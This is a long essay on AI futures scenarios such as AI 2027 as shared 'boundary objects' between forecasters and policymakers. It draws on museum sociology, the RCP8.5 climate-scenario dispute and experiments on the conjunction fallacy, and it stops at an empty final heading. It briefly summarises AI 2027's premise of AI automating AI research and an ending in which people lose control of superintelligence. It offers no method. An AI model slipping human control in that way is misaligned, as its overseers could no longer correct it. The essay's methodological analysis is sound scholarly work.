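# AI Scenarios Between Forecasters and Policymakers: Shared Stories, Different Readings

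## What a boundary object is and what a scenario is

AI 2027 is a story about the near future of artificial intelligence, told mostly month by month. The AI Futures Project, a small research organisation in Berkeley, California, published it in April 2025. In the story, an American company builds AI systems that take over the work of AI research. Progress then speeds up, and around the end of 2027 the company reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The story has two endings, one in which people lose control of the AI and one in which the company slows down and a small group keeps control. Other groups have written similar scenarios, and officials play through similar crises in exercises.

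Three people might read AI 2027 for different reasons. A technical forecaster, who estimates the pace of AI progress from trends, models and knowledge of the laboratories, looks first at the dates and the reasoning behind them. She may care little how the story ends. An official in a defence ministry uses the dates mainly to judge how long there would be to act. He wants a crisis to plan against, so he looks for the first sign of it, what China would do, and which decision his own office would have to make. A newspaper reader, who has probably learned of the story from an article, wants to know whether to believe it and what it would mean for her job and her children.

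Forecasters and officials can discuss AI 2027 with one another, and each will recognise what the others are talking about. Sociologists use the term "boundary object" for something that several communities use together but understand differently. People disagree about what this sharing does. A common story may let forecasters and officials think together about a problem that neither group could handle alone, or it may carry the forecasters' contested assumptions to people who have no way to question them.

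### The museum at Berkeley

The term "boundary object" became widely used through *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), a study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist, and James Griesemer, a philosopher of science, wanted to explain how people with little in common produce reliable knowledge together. They rejected the usual answer, that such people must first agree.

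Annie Montague Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for it. She saw California's wildlife disappearing and wanted a record of it. Joseph Grinnell, the museum's director, thought that environmental change drove natural selection, and to show it he needed exact records, over decades, of which animals lived where. The amateur collectors who brought in specimens enjoyed the expeditions, cared about conservation and wanted scientists to take them seriously. Backwoods trappers wanted money. Alexander complained in a letter that she could hardly get a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull. The university's administrators judged the museum by the funds and prestige it brought in.

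Grinnell standardised the work without anyone reconciling these aims. Collectors had to record the habitat and time of capture in a notebook with a fixed format, and preserve the animal in a fixed way. Amateurs could learn this without knowing any evolutionary theory, and produce specimens and notes that professionals could use. A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without a label is "just dead meat", so the label mattered as much as the animal.

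They also shared California itself. Alexander and Grinnell collected only within the state, which suited the conservationists, the university, which had a duty to the people of the state, and Grinnell, who gained a natural laboratory. The collectors' maps showed campsites and trails. The biologists' maps had the same outline but were filled with shaded areas representing "life zones", an ecological concept.

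Star and Griesemer defined boundary objects as things "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". When the groups use such an object together, it has only a loose structure. When one group takes it away for its own work, that group gives it a tight one. They described four types and said that the list was incomplete:

- a repository, such as a library or a museum collection, from which each group takes what it needs;
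- an ideal type, such as the concept of a species, which describes no single animal exactly and is adaptable because it is vague;
- an object with coincident boundaries, such as California, where the outline is common and the contents differ;
- a standardised form, such as the sheet that a collector filled in for each animal.

An AI scenario fits none of these neatly. Its basic plot (AI takes over AI research, two great powers race, a crisis follows) is vague enough to serve as an ideal type. But the full text of AI 2027 is very specific, and two readers may share the outline while thinking of quite different passages, much as the campers and the biologists shared the shape of the state.

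The 1989 paper also discusses an account by the sociologists Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law of how scientists enlist allies. In that account, scientists reinterpret other people's concerns to fit their own programme until everyone has to go through the scientists to pursue them. Star and Griesemer thought this too one-sided for the museum, where several parties were recruiting one another at once and each had to leave the others' interests intact. But it may fit some uses of AI scenarios. If officials come to describe their own job in the forecasters' terms, and the forecasters learn nothing from the officials, then the forecasters have recruited the officials, and the scenario is not working as a boundary object, which requires influence in more than one direction.

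The museum has limits as a guide to AI scenarios. It is a single, successful institution, and Star and Griesemer acknowledge that its archive favours the director and the patron over the trappers. They also called their own discussion suggestive rather than conclusive. A more important difference for AI is that laypeople at Berkeley supplied material from which experts drew conclusions, whereas laypeople who use an AI scenario act on conclusions that experts supply. A trapper lost nothing if Grinnell's theory of evolution was wrong, but an official who shifts a budget because of a technical premise can lose a good deal if that premise is wrong.

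### What does not count as a boundary object

Many who took up the concept kept only one part of it, interpretive flexibility, which is the capacity of one object to mean different things to different groups. Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* ("This is not a boundary object!"), objected that the concept has two other components. One is the structure that an object gets from the information and work needs of the groups using it. The other is the movement back and forth between the loose common version and the tailored local ones.

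Audiences at her lectures kept asking whether everything was a boundary object, even a word, the national flag, the Bible or the Beatles. In the essay's German translation, in *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (2017), she answers that any of these could become one under certain conditions, but that the concept is most useful at the scale of organisations. She agrees that people read the American flag differently, but thinks this adds little to the analysis. She would rather study the people who make, advertise and distribute flags, and how they arrange their work. A single word might qualify if archaeologists and classicists were working together to decipher it on the Rosetta Stone.

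By this standard, AI 2027 is a boundary object only if different groups use it to work together, however many people read it. The newspaper reader interprets the story, as people interpret a flag, but she does no joint work with the forecaster. It might be a boundary object for the official if his staff and the forecasters used it to decide which warning signs to watch for.

One of the examples Star gives of where the idea came from shows that an object can coordinate people very well while being wrong about its subject. David Ferrier, a nineteenth-century British physician and physiologist, mapped the functions of a monkey's brain by applying electric current to its surface. He had no human subjects, so he copied the circles from the monkey map onto a drawing of a human brain. Star compares this to laying a plan of the Paris metro over Cleveland to explain Cleveland's traffic. The paper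 was still a great success. Clinicians and laboratory researchers could point to the same drawing and exchange data over it, and those who needed a real map adapted it to the task.

Charlotte Lee raised a different difficulty in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts* (2007). The standard examples, such as forms, maps and school grades, already have a standardised structure, and she asked how groups begin without one. Writers and readers of AI scenarios are closer to that position than to Grinnell's. They have no common form on which writers must record their premises, and no convention for where officials should look for them.

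The related idea of a trading zone, from the historian of physics Peter Galison, focuses on exchange between groups. In a trading zone, two groups exchange things by rules they both accept, although they disagree about the meaning of what they exchange, or even of the exchange itself. Groups that keep trading often develop a contact language, which may start as jargon for one narrow purpose and grow much richer.

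### Four kinds of document and how each can fail

People use the words "forecast" and "scenario" loosely, and much of the disagreement over AI 2027 depends on the difference between them. Asking what would count as failure for each helps to distinguish them.

A forecast states how likely an event is, or when someone expects it, in a form that others can later score. One example is a 20 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, will exist by the end of a given year. Definitions of AGI differ, so the forecaster has to choose one before anyone can score her. Her forecasts fail if events go against them, though a single miss proves little when the claim is a probability. If a good forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 20 per cent chance, about twenty should happen.

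A scenario is a connected account of one way the future could unfold, which need not be the most likely way. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) explains that scenarios let decision-makers prepare for futures that are plausible without being likely. Likelihood is the wrong test of a scenario because even a story made of likely steps is often unlikely as a whole. If a story has ten steps, and each is 90 per cent likely given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35 per cent. Most stories have more steps than that, and less likely ones. A scenario fails if its steps do not follow from one another or if its readers would have made the same plans without it, not merely because events turn out differently.

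The year in which a scenario is set can mislead readers about when its author expects the event to happen. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20 per cent chance of happening in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 8 per cent in 2030, and spreads the remainder thinly over later years. Her mode, the most likely year, is 2027. Her median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is 2030, because the running total first passes 50 per cent in that year. She can honestly set her story in 2027 while believing that the event probably won't happen that year, and a reader who sees only the story can't know this.

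In a tabletop exercise, also called a wargame, participants take roles and respond to a fictional crisis as a facilitator describes it in stages. Armed forces have long trained officers this way, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that analysts were gaming nuclear catastrophes in the 1960s. Such an exercise fails if the players learn nothing about their own choices, or if the designers' rules determine the outcome regardless of what the players do. It should not be judged by whether its crisis later occurs.

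A recommendation is advice to someone about what to do. It fails if an available alternative would have had a better result, or if the recipient lacks the power to carry it out.

Real documents mix scenarios and forecasts. AI 2027 includes forecasts alongside its story, so a critic who thinks 2027 is too early can fairly judge it as a forecast. Defenders can reply that it is only a scenario, but that means giving up much of the urgency readers felt, which came from the dates.

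### From nuclear war to oil

Planners used scenarios long before they applied them to AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace the method to 1960s strategists such as Herman Kahn of RAND, a research institute whose early work was advising the US Air Force. Kahn was best known for his work on nuclear war between great powers. Statistics were of little help without a series of past cases to study, so he wrote out how such a war might start and proceed. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points.

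Royal Dutch Shell made scenario planning famous in business. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, it helped Shell come through the 1973 oil crisis much better than other oil companies. Pierre Wack, who had led scenario work at Shell, described that work in two articles in 1985. The approach now associated with Shell, which scholars call "intuitive logics", descends from Kahn's.

The Shell case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It is one success, and an insider wrote the best-known account of it. Firms whose scenarios misled them had less reason to publish. Shell's managers also knew the oil business, so if a planner's premise about producing countries or refinery capacity looked wrong to them, they could explain why. A minister can seldom do the same when reading a scenario about the automation of AI research.

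### What a story can join and what it can hide

The case for stories is that nobody is an expert on the whole problem. One person knows how laboratories train models. Others know the supply of chips, the security of data centres, the powers of an American president or the politics of the Chinese Communist Party. Each can write down an estimate, but a table of these estimates may look complete even when they contradict one another. A writer who has to put events in order finds the contradictions. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model in March, does the government learn of it before or after the company builds the next one? Does the president then have any lawful way to intervene, and would the chips be available? A security specialist and a lawyer can both answer such questions, even if they have never read each other's papers.

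The case against stories starts from the same continuity, since later chapters depend on what happens in earlier ones. Suppose the forecasters assume a fast takeoff, meaning that AI goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. This is a built-in assumption, one they take as given without asking readers whether it is true. An official who asks what his department should do in the ninth month has already granted it, perhaps without noticing that specialists disagree about it. Any expertise he then contributes is about a world the forecasters chose.

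A defender of scenarios can answer that planners work from assumptions all the time, and that a general can prepare for an invasion without expecting one. This holds as long as people can consider a premise without coming to believe it. Psychologists have examined this in experiments on how stories change judgements of likelihood.

In climate policy, one metric both connected scientists with policymakers and hid a choice that the scientists had left open. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* examines how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, came to influence governments. In the late 1980s some governments wanted agreements that covered several greenhouse gases, so they needed a way to compare them. Scientists supplied the Global Warming Potential, which converts a quantity of any gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming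 effect. The gases stay in the atmosphere for different lengths of time, so the result depends heavily on the period one chooses. By the IPCC's recent figures, a tonne of methane counts as about eighty tonnes of carbon dioxide over twenty years but under thirty over a hundred. The IPCC's first assessment report offered values for three periods "as candidates for discussion". Policymakers treated the metric as a plain fact about the climate and built emission targets and carbon markets on it.

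Governments could hardly have bargained over several gases at once without a number like this. But it also let them bargain for years without arguing about the time horizon, which is partly a judgement about how much the near future matters. Both effects came from the metric's simplicity, which let negotiators adopt it without taking on the scientists' doubts.

### Four questions for each case

The evidence for whether an AI scenario brought knowledge together or hid a premise differs from case to case, but the same four questions apply to each.

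Star's complaint about flags leads to the question of who used a scenario and for what. People use a scenario when they do a piece of work with it, such as revising an estimate, running an exercise, drafting a policy or moving money. Downloads, press coverage and a politician's remark that he has read it are evidence only of attention.

A scenario works as a boundary object only if it stays recognisably the same thing for every group that uses it. The maps of California differed in their details but had a common outline. A scenario can lose that common core as it passes from one group to another. If forecasters have in mind a spread of probabilities over many years, and officials have in mind a prediction that the world ends in 2027, the two groups share little beyond the scenario's title.

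We can also ask whether users' objections changed the object. Star describes a case where they did not. The same Victorian brain researchers gave the families of epileptic patients printed sheets for recording seizures. The families filled in the boxes and used the margins for details that didn't fit, such as too much hot soup the day before, exposure to the night air or a carriage ride alone. The doctors filed the sheets and ignored the margins. Objections can also be strong enough to discredit the object. In 2007 the IPCC published a box of figures for the emission cuts that rich countries would have to make to keep warming below 2 °C. Lahn recounts that many kinds of negotiators accepted it as a basis for sharing the effort. Then the scientists behind it published matching figures for developing countries, critics attacked these as unfair, and the box lost its authority. For an AI scenario,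 evidence that objections changed it would be a revised date, a changed rule or a new ending that its makers can trace to somebody outside their own circle.

One test of a boundary object is whether a non-expert can both find its assumptions and vary them. A scenario may list every premise in a technical appendix that an official cannot follow, or state a premise plainly but give him no way to see what changes without it. The time horizon of the Global Warming Potential passes the test for anyone who knows to ask about it, because the IPCC printed values for three time horizons and a negotiator could compare them. An equivalent AI scenario would let the official double the length of the takeoff and see which of his decisions still made sense.

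## Climate and land-use scenarios: an earlier case of one story with many users

The IPCC has used scenarios since its first assessment report in 1990. Scholars have studied them as boundary objects for longer than any other kind of scenario, so there are decades of evidence on what happens when physicists, economists and diplomats work from the same account of the future.

A climate scenario begins as a storyline about population, economic growth, technology and policy. Economists and energy specialists turn it into numbers with integrated assessment models, which represent the world's economy, energy supply and land use together. These models produce a pathway of human greenhouse gas emissions and land use up to 2100. Climate modellers feed the pathway into Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, the oceans and the carbon cycle. Other researchers use the simulated heat and rainfall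 to estimate effects on harvests, rivers or health. The IPCC assesses all this work, and governments use its reports in treaty negotiations.

These groups need different things from the same pathway. The climate modeller needs the emissions and land use, but can ignore the politics behind them. Which country emits a tonne of carbon dioxide hardly matters to her model, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere. The economist needs the storyline to work out what it would cost to depart from it. An engineer planning flood defences needs the projected rainfall. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who set out the newest generation of scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, call their storylines illustrative because many different societies could produce the same emissions. An impact researcher can therefore combine one climate simulation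 with several accounts of how rich or populous the world becomes.

Climate negotiators mostly want a temperature figure. The UN climate convention of 1992 committed governments to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate, without specifying how much warming was dangerous. The European Union settled on a limit of 2 °C in 1996, trusting that the figure came from science, and the convention's members adopted it in 2010. Lahn points out that scientists usually regard the limit as a political choice, and some think its scientific basis is weak. Still, even the developing countries and activists who thought 2 °C unsafe kept negotiating in temperatures, asking the IPCC to analyse 1 °C or 1.5 °C instead.

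Some assumptions get lost between these groups. In every scenario of the newest set, climate change does no damage, and harvests, energy use and economic growth develop as if the climate had stayed the same. Van Vuuren and colleagues left the damage out on purpose, because impact researchers will add it later and would otherwise count it twice. They warn that they consider the scenarios plausible only if this damage is ignored, which matters most for the hottest scenarios. Researchers who work with the models can understand this, but a finance minister who sees a chart of steady growth in a world more than three degrees warmer could easily conclude that warming does little economic harm.

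Pathways can also make a policy look more available than it is. Lahn cites work by Silke Beck and Martin Mahony on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide). By including it in their pathways, the modellers helped make it a legitimate option in climate politics and may have drawn attention away from other measures.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

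The longest dispute over a single climate scenario concerns Representative Concentration Pathway 8.5, or RCP8.5. It was the highest of four pathways that researchers prepared for climate modellers around 2011. The number is the pathway's radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that human emissions cause by 2100, in watts per square metre. The other three reach 2.6, 4.5 and 6.0.

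Riahi, Rao and colleagues described the scenario in *RCP 8.5* (2011). They assumed a large population, slow income growth, modest technical progress and no climate policy, which together led to high energy demand and emissions. They wrote that its "main purpose" was to serve as input to the climate models for the IPCC's next report, and they did not present it as typical. According to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, its designers meant its emissions to be higher than those in about 90% of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature.

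An improbable pathway can still be very useful to a climate modeller. Strong warming is easy to distinguish from the climate's natural variability, whereas a modeller comparing two mild scenarios may need many runs to see any difference between them. Some risks also appear only at high temperatures.

Vocabulary probably contributed to the confusion. In scenario research, a baseline is a future without climate policy, against which economists measure what a policy achieves. Riahi and colleagues used RCP8.5 this way when they added limits on emissions to the storyline and found it technically possible to bring the forcing down to the level of any of the other three pathways. To most people, though, a baseline is what happens if nobody does anything unusual. Some researchers called RCP8.5 "business as usual" in their papers, which suggested that it was the likely result of inaction, when it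 was only one possible result and an extreme one.

After the IPCC's first report, the American and Russian delegations succeeded in keeping climate policy out of the assumptions behind the next scenarios, according to Pedersen, Gomes and colleagues in *Science-policy* (2025). RCP8.5 descends from a storyline called A2, which IPCC authors wrote under that rule. The four RCPs did include pathways with climate policy, but none was designed to show where existing policies would lead, so readers who wanted that had to choose a substitute.

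RCP8.5 did not look like an absurd choice in 2011. Global carbon dioxide emissions had risen 30 per cent in a decade, coal use had risen nearly 50 per cent, and clean alternatives were still expensive in most countries. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, when their growth flattened. Over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5.

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi objected in 2017 that RCP8.5 required people to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century, which they thought exceptionally unlikely. In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters brought the objection to a much wider audience with a comment in *Nature* titled "Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading". The label persisted even in coverage of their argument. Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than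 Thought* said the scenario had been meant to give policymakers a glimpse of a "business as usual" world.

Some climate scientists disliked the *Nature* comment. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Mann (2020) complained that Ted Nordhaus, founder of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, had already written a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece that relied on a similar article by Hausfather and dismissed the need for rapid emission cuts. RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, published a scale that NASA's Gavin Schmidt had proposed for judging how much the criticism mattered, from rewriting every paper from scratch down to editing a sentence or two. According to the post, merely dropping the phrase "business as usual" would be fine but "just not very substantive".

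This is a good reply for climate physics, because a simulation of what 8.5 watts per square metre does to Arctic ice is equally sound whether or not the world ever gets there. But an official who uses that simulation to decide how high to build a sea wall needs to know whether he is planning for the expected case or for a disaster, so the edited sentence may be the most important one in the paper for him.

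Defenders had a stronger argument, which was that the climate's response to emissions is uncertain. Warming may release carbon dioxide and methane from natural sources, so a given amount of human emissions could heat the planet more than the standard estimate. In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate for RCP8.5 was 4.3 °C of warming late in the century. The highest scenario in the new set has a central estimate of about 3.3 °C in 2100, with a range of 2.5 to 4.4 °C. At the top of that range, the world could emit far less than RCP8.5 assumed and still end up about as hot. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from the IAMC, the consortium of scenario modellers, also warns that warming could exceed 4 °C.

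### Retiring a scenario

Van Vuuren and colleagues judge that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the direct successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They cite Hausfather and Peters in support, so one can trace the change to critics of RCP8.5, though it came six years after the *Nature* comment and nine years after the coal argument.

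The new set has seven scenarios, named only for their emissions, from High to Very Low and Low-to-Negative. In the High scenario, governments roll back climate policies, cooperation fails and the fall in renewable costs may stop. The designers state that this is not business as usual. The Medium scenario continues the policies in force in 2025, but they refuse to call it "most likely". They assign no probabilities to the scenarios because researchers in the field disagree on the judgements needed to estimate them. A scenario only has to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood, and they admit that this is subjective.

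On 16 May 2026 President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues, including Hausfather, replied that the IPCC had neither produced the scenario nor made any such admission, and that nobody had designed it as a prediction. A White House executive order had made a more careful criticism a year earlier. It listed federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science, and correctly noted that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. Opponents of climate policy were using a correction that climate researchers had made themselves.

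Chris Smith, who helped design the new set, told Carbon Brief, the website that published *Factcheck*, that RCP8.5 was a plausible future in 2010 and that people have since made it implausible by slowing the growth of emissions. Critics of its coal assumptions thought it was a poor guide even to a world without climate policy. Emissions since 2011 cannot settle this, because a scenario that assumes inaction is very hard to score once people have acted. Governments did adopt climate policies, which also helped make renewables cheap.

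The new set has not ended the dispute. In September 2026 Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and long-standing critic of RCP8.5, objected to a *New York Times* article, co-written by Hausfather, that called the new scenarios "forecasts". In *Fool Us Once* (2026), Pielke argued that the article's writers were using the scenarios to "smuggle" RCP8.5 back into the debate. His own calculation, in *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (2026), gives a median of 2.1 °C for scenarios consistent with recent emissions, with no median above 3 °C. Detlef van Vuuren puts the world's present course at 2.5 to 3 °C. The two estimates overlap, and much of the remaining dispute is about how prominently to show the worst case.

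The bottom of the range also moved, with much less publicity. Warming in the lowest new scenario peaks at about 1.7 °C, so none of the seven keeps warming below 1.5 °C throughout.

### What officials want from scenarios

Researchers who study how governments use science often name three conditions for usable knowledge. Credibility means people trust the data and methods. Salience means the knowledge is relevant to a decision they face and reaches them in time. Legitimacy means they see the process behind it as fair and open to their perspective.

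Pedersen and colleagues used these conditions in a survey of the officials who coordinate climate policy for members of the UN climate convention. They approached 278 officials and received 57 responses, 17 of them incomplete, so the results are only suggestive. Of the 44 officials who answered a question about how well they knew emissions scenarios, 32 said they knew them at least a little, including 16 of the 19 from rich countries and 16 of the 25 from other countries.

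The officials rated emissions scenarios as relevant, at 4.2 out of 5 for international treaties and 4.0 for national policy. When asked what to improve, 77 per cent wanted simpler communication, but 21 of the 57 also wanted more detail about their own countries, and it is hard to provide both. One EU official said their country had based its carbon-neutral plans on scenarios published in 2000 because the data for the newer ones were too complex. Many officials, especially from the poorest countries, also wanted a single best-guess scenario, which the makers of the global sets have always declined to supply.

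Disputes over the scenarios' legitimacy began early. In the 1990s researchers from developing countries complained that the IPCC's second set of scenarios lacked their perspective, and the IPCC broadened the team that wrote the third. After further criticism it handed scenario development to outside researchers, yet some delegates still think the global South is poorly represented. For the newest set, Van Vuuren and colleagues consulted an advisory group of more than 80 people from around the world and held two rounds of review before submitting their paper. They left fairness between countries out of the scenarios' explicit assumptions because global climate models do not respond to it consistently. This reason is technically sound but may not satisfy delegates whose main concern is fairness.

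Opening the process further can make scenarios more legitimate but less credible. About 61 per cent of the surveyed officials thought scenarios would become more relevant if policymakers helped develop them, but those who knew scenarios best were less keen. Some feared that officials with no commitment to cutting emissions would obstruct the work. The United States and Russia succeeded in removing climate policy from the early scenarios, which suggests this fear was reasonable.

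Dutch ministries have worked with scenarios for decades. *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (Dammers, van 't Klooster and de Wit, 2019) reports a survey of staff in government departments and related research institutes in which nearly everyone knew of scenarios and more than 90 per cent used them. But officials often did not use them as the makers intended, which was to test a policy against several futures. Planners of the Randstad, the urban region that includes Amsterdam and Rotterdam, considered only the two scenarios with high economic growth. When the financial crisis came in 2008, they could not tell which of their planned investments would still be worth making. Analysts who calculated the costs and benefits of widening motorways usually presented only the scenario with the fastest growth in traffic and described it as a middle estimate.

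The officials did this partly because ministries, provinces and companies bargaining over a plan need one set of figures that everyone accepts. The Randstad's project leader also saw high growth as a goal as well as a possibility. A less respectable reason was that analysts sometimes came under pressure to calculate only with fast traffic growth, because it made a road look like better value. Dammers and colleagues work for an agency that produces scenarios, so they are naturally inclined to complain about improper use, but they also concede that many scenario studies give officials little practical guidance.

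They also make a useful change to the three conditions, replacing credibility with plausibility and imaginative power, because nobody can reduce uncertainty about the future in the way that better measurements reduce uncertainty about the present. By that standard, RCP8.5 began with both and later lost its plausibility but kept its imaginative power.

The motorway analysts and the researchers who wrote "business as usual" made much the same mistake by treating the top scenario in a set as the central one. When the makers of a set decline to name a central case, some users will pick their own, and they are more likely to pick a scenario that is dramatic or convenient.

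### The reindeer herders' problem

Even a small in-person exercise can change how others see the researchers who run it. *How boundary objects help to perform roles of science arbiter, honest broker* (Sarkki, Heikkinen and colleagues, 2020) describes a scenario workshop that the researchers held with officials from Finland's environmental administration. The workshop was about how different ways of governing land use would affect the sustainability of reindeer herding in northern Finland. The researchers had worked with herders before, and they wrote short scenarios to show the officials how the herders defined the problem.

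They describe their part using roles that Pielke had popularised in an earlier book. They began as science arbiters, who answer factual questions, by presenting what they had learned from the herders. Then they acted as honest brokers, who widen the range of choices, and discussed alternative futures with the officials. Others eventually saw them as issue advocates, who narrow the choices towards a preferred one, because the exercise had left the officials with fewer policies that looked desirable.

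This is the researchers' own account of one workshop, so it cannot show how often such a thing happens. But it can happen without bad faith. If a scenario starts from the herders' problem, policies that ignore the problem turn out badly in it. Any story written around a particular danger will likewise make whatever would have averted that danger look good.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

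Scenarios can quickly get separated from their caveats. Riahi and colleagues stated the purpose of RCP8.5 in the introduction to their paper, but later authors still treated it as the expected future. Writers of AI scenarios who explain that their story is not a prediction can expect much the same. If they revise a scenario in light of new evidence, they can also expect someone to call the revision an admission that they were wrong.

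Climate scenarios come in sets, which helps sceptical readers. A reader who doubted RCP8.5 could turn to RCP4.5, which came in the same format and had been run through the same climate models, and see what difference lower emissions made. A reader of a single AI story cannot make such a comparison, although some groups have begun to prepare sets of AI scenarios for governments. The Dutch evidence suggests that a set helps only if its users look at more than one of the scenarios.

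Climate scenarios also have a large institution behind them, with advisory groups, public review and modelling centres around the world. This makes hidden assumptions easier to find, but it takes years. For the previous generation of scenarios, about five years passed between the first scenario data and the last climate model runs, and by then some of the years being projected were already over. Climate planners can tolerate this delay when they are looking ahead to 2100, but if a story covers the next two or three years of AI, a review this slow would finish after the events.

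The most important difference is that climate researchers share a physical model. They disagree about how sensitive the climate is, but they can express this as a range for one quantity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Modellers first used this number to compare their models. In 1995 the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, presented the estimated range, then 1.5 to 4.5 °C, to the first conference of the climate convention's members. Policymakers' interest gave scientists a new reason to narrow it. People on both sides of the RCP8.5 dispute could accept such estimates and confine their argument to coal, renewables and policy. They also had annual emission figures to check the pathway against.

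AI forecasters have no similar model for estimating how much faster research will go if a laboratory doubles its computing power, or how a given level of capability would affect an economy or a military balance. They have measurements, such as benchmark scores and the length of tasks AI systems can finish, but they disagree about what these imply for the speed of a takeoff. An official who finds an AI scenario implausible may therefore be unable to say whether he doubts its starting figures or the reasoning that leads from them to the crisis.

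## Experiments on how stories change judgements of likelihood

Scenario planning requires people to think through a premise without coming to believe it. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied how well people manage this, mostly with students and members of the public, and rarely with AI as the subject. They have found that a well-made story can make people judge an event more likely, but that stories are often barely more persuasive than plain argument.

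### The invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, reported a test they had run in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability both that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations that year.

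The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both events contains the suspension. Yet the forecasters gave the combination a probability of 0.47 per cent on average, and the suspension alone 0.14 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman called this error, judging a combination of events more likely than one of the events alone, the conjunction fallacy. Students made the same error about natural disasters. They put the probability of a flood that drowned more than a thousand people somewhere in North America at 2.2 per cent, and the probability of a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood at 3.1 per cent.

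The error depends heavily on a causal link. In another test, 58 per cent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the age referred to a second, unrelated man, the share fell to 29 per cent. In crime stories, naming a motive made a killing seem more likely if the motive explained the act well, seemed fairly likely in itself and wasn't the first thing that came to mind; good scenario writers look for such causes.

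Tversky and Kahneman thought that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are together. The first probability is usually higher, and it raises their estimate of the second. A reader of an AI scenario could make the same mistake. She might think superintelligence is quite likely within a year of AI taking over AI research. That estimate is reasonable for the last step, but it doesn't include the chance that AI takes over the research in the first place.

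Each group of forecasters saw only one of the two statements. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, points out that they therefore can't be excused on the grounds that they read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". Yudkowsky also invites readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions.

A better objection is that the first group may not have thought of Poland. In that case 0.14 per cent was too low, and the mention of an invasion gave the second group useful information. The two averages are inconsistent, but the experiment cannot show which was further from the truth. This matters for AI scenarios because their writers often say they are drawing attention to a danger people have overlooked.

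Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews a more general criticism by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argued that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked instead how many men out of a hundred were in each group, only about a quarter did. A forecaster can similarly ask officials to imagine a hundred runs of the next five years and say in how many the story comes true, although nobody can count the actual outcomes of such runs.

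### Eight steps at 80 per cent

If a story has eight steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 17 per cent chance of coming true. With a 90 per cent chance at each step, that rises to about 43 per cent.

But few people care whether a story comes true in every detail. They care about an outcome, such as people losing control of AI, which could come about in other ways. The chance of the outcome is

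P(outcome) = P(story) + P(not the story) × P(outcome if not the story).

Suppose the story has a 17 per cent chance of happening and always ends in the outcome. If the outcome also happens in 40 per cent of the futures where the story doesn't, the outcome's total chance is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.40, or about 50 per cent. If it happens in only 10 per cent of those futures, the total is about 25 per cent. The 17 per cent is therefore a minimum for the broad claim, and a critic who multiplies the steps still has to estimate how likely the other routes are.

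It becomes a maximum if the outcome needs all eight steps. A theft by foreign spies may make a story more exciting without being necessary for its ending, whereas a very fast takeoff presumably does require AI to speed up AI research a great deal. It therefore helps if the writer works out which steps the conclusion does not need.

Critics can also misuse the multiplication. Sixteen steps at 80 per cent each have a combined probability of less than 3 per cent, so a critic can make any event look absurdly unlikely by splitting the path to it into enough steps and giving each one the same odds. A critic who splits an 80 per cent step into two equally likely steps should give each about 89 per cent.

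The same arithmetic applies to reassuring stories. A safety plan that depends on eight steps, each of which works nine times in ten, fails 57 per cent of the time. Yet no single way of failing is very likely. The plan has a 10 per cent chance of failing at the first step, and a chance of under 5 per cent of reaching the last step and failing there. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge likelihood by scenarios favour an outcome reached through one sequence of likely steps over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. An official who compares the story of the plan working with one story of it failing will trust the plan too much.

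### Open-minded experts and too many futures
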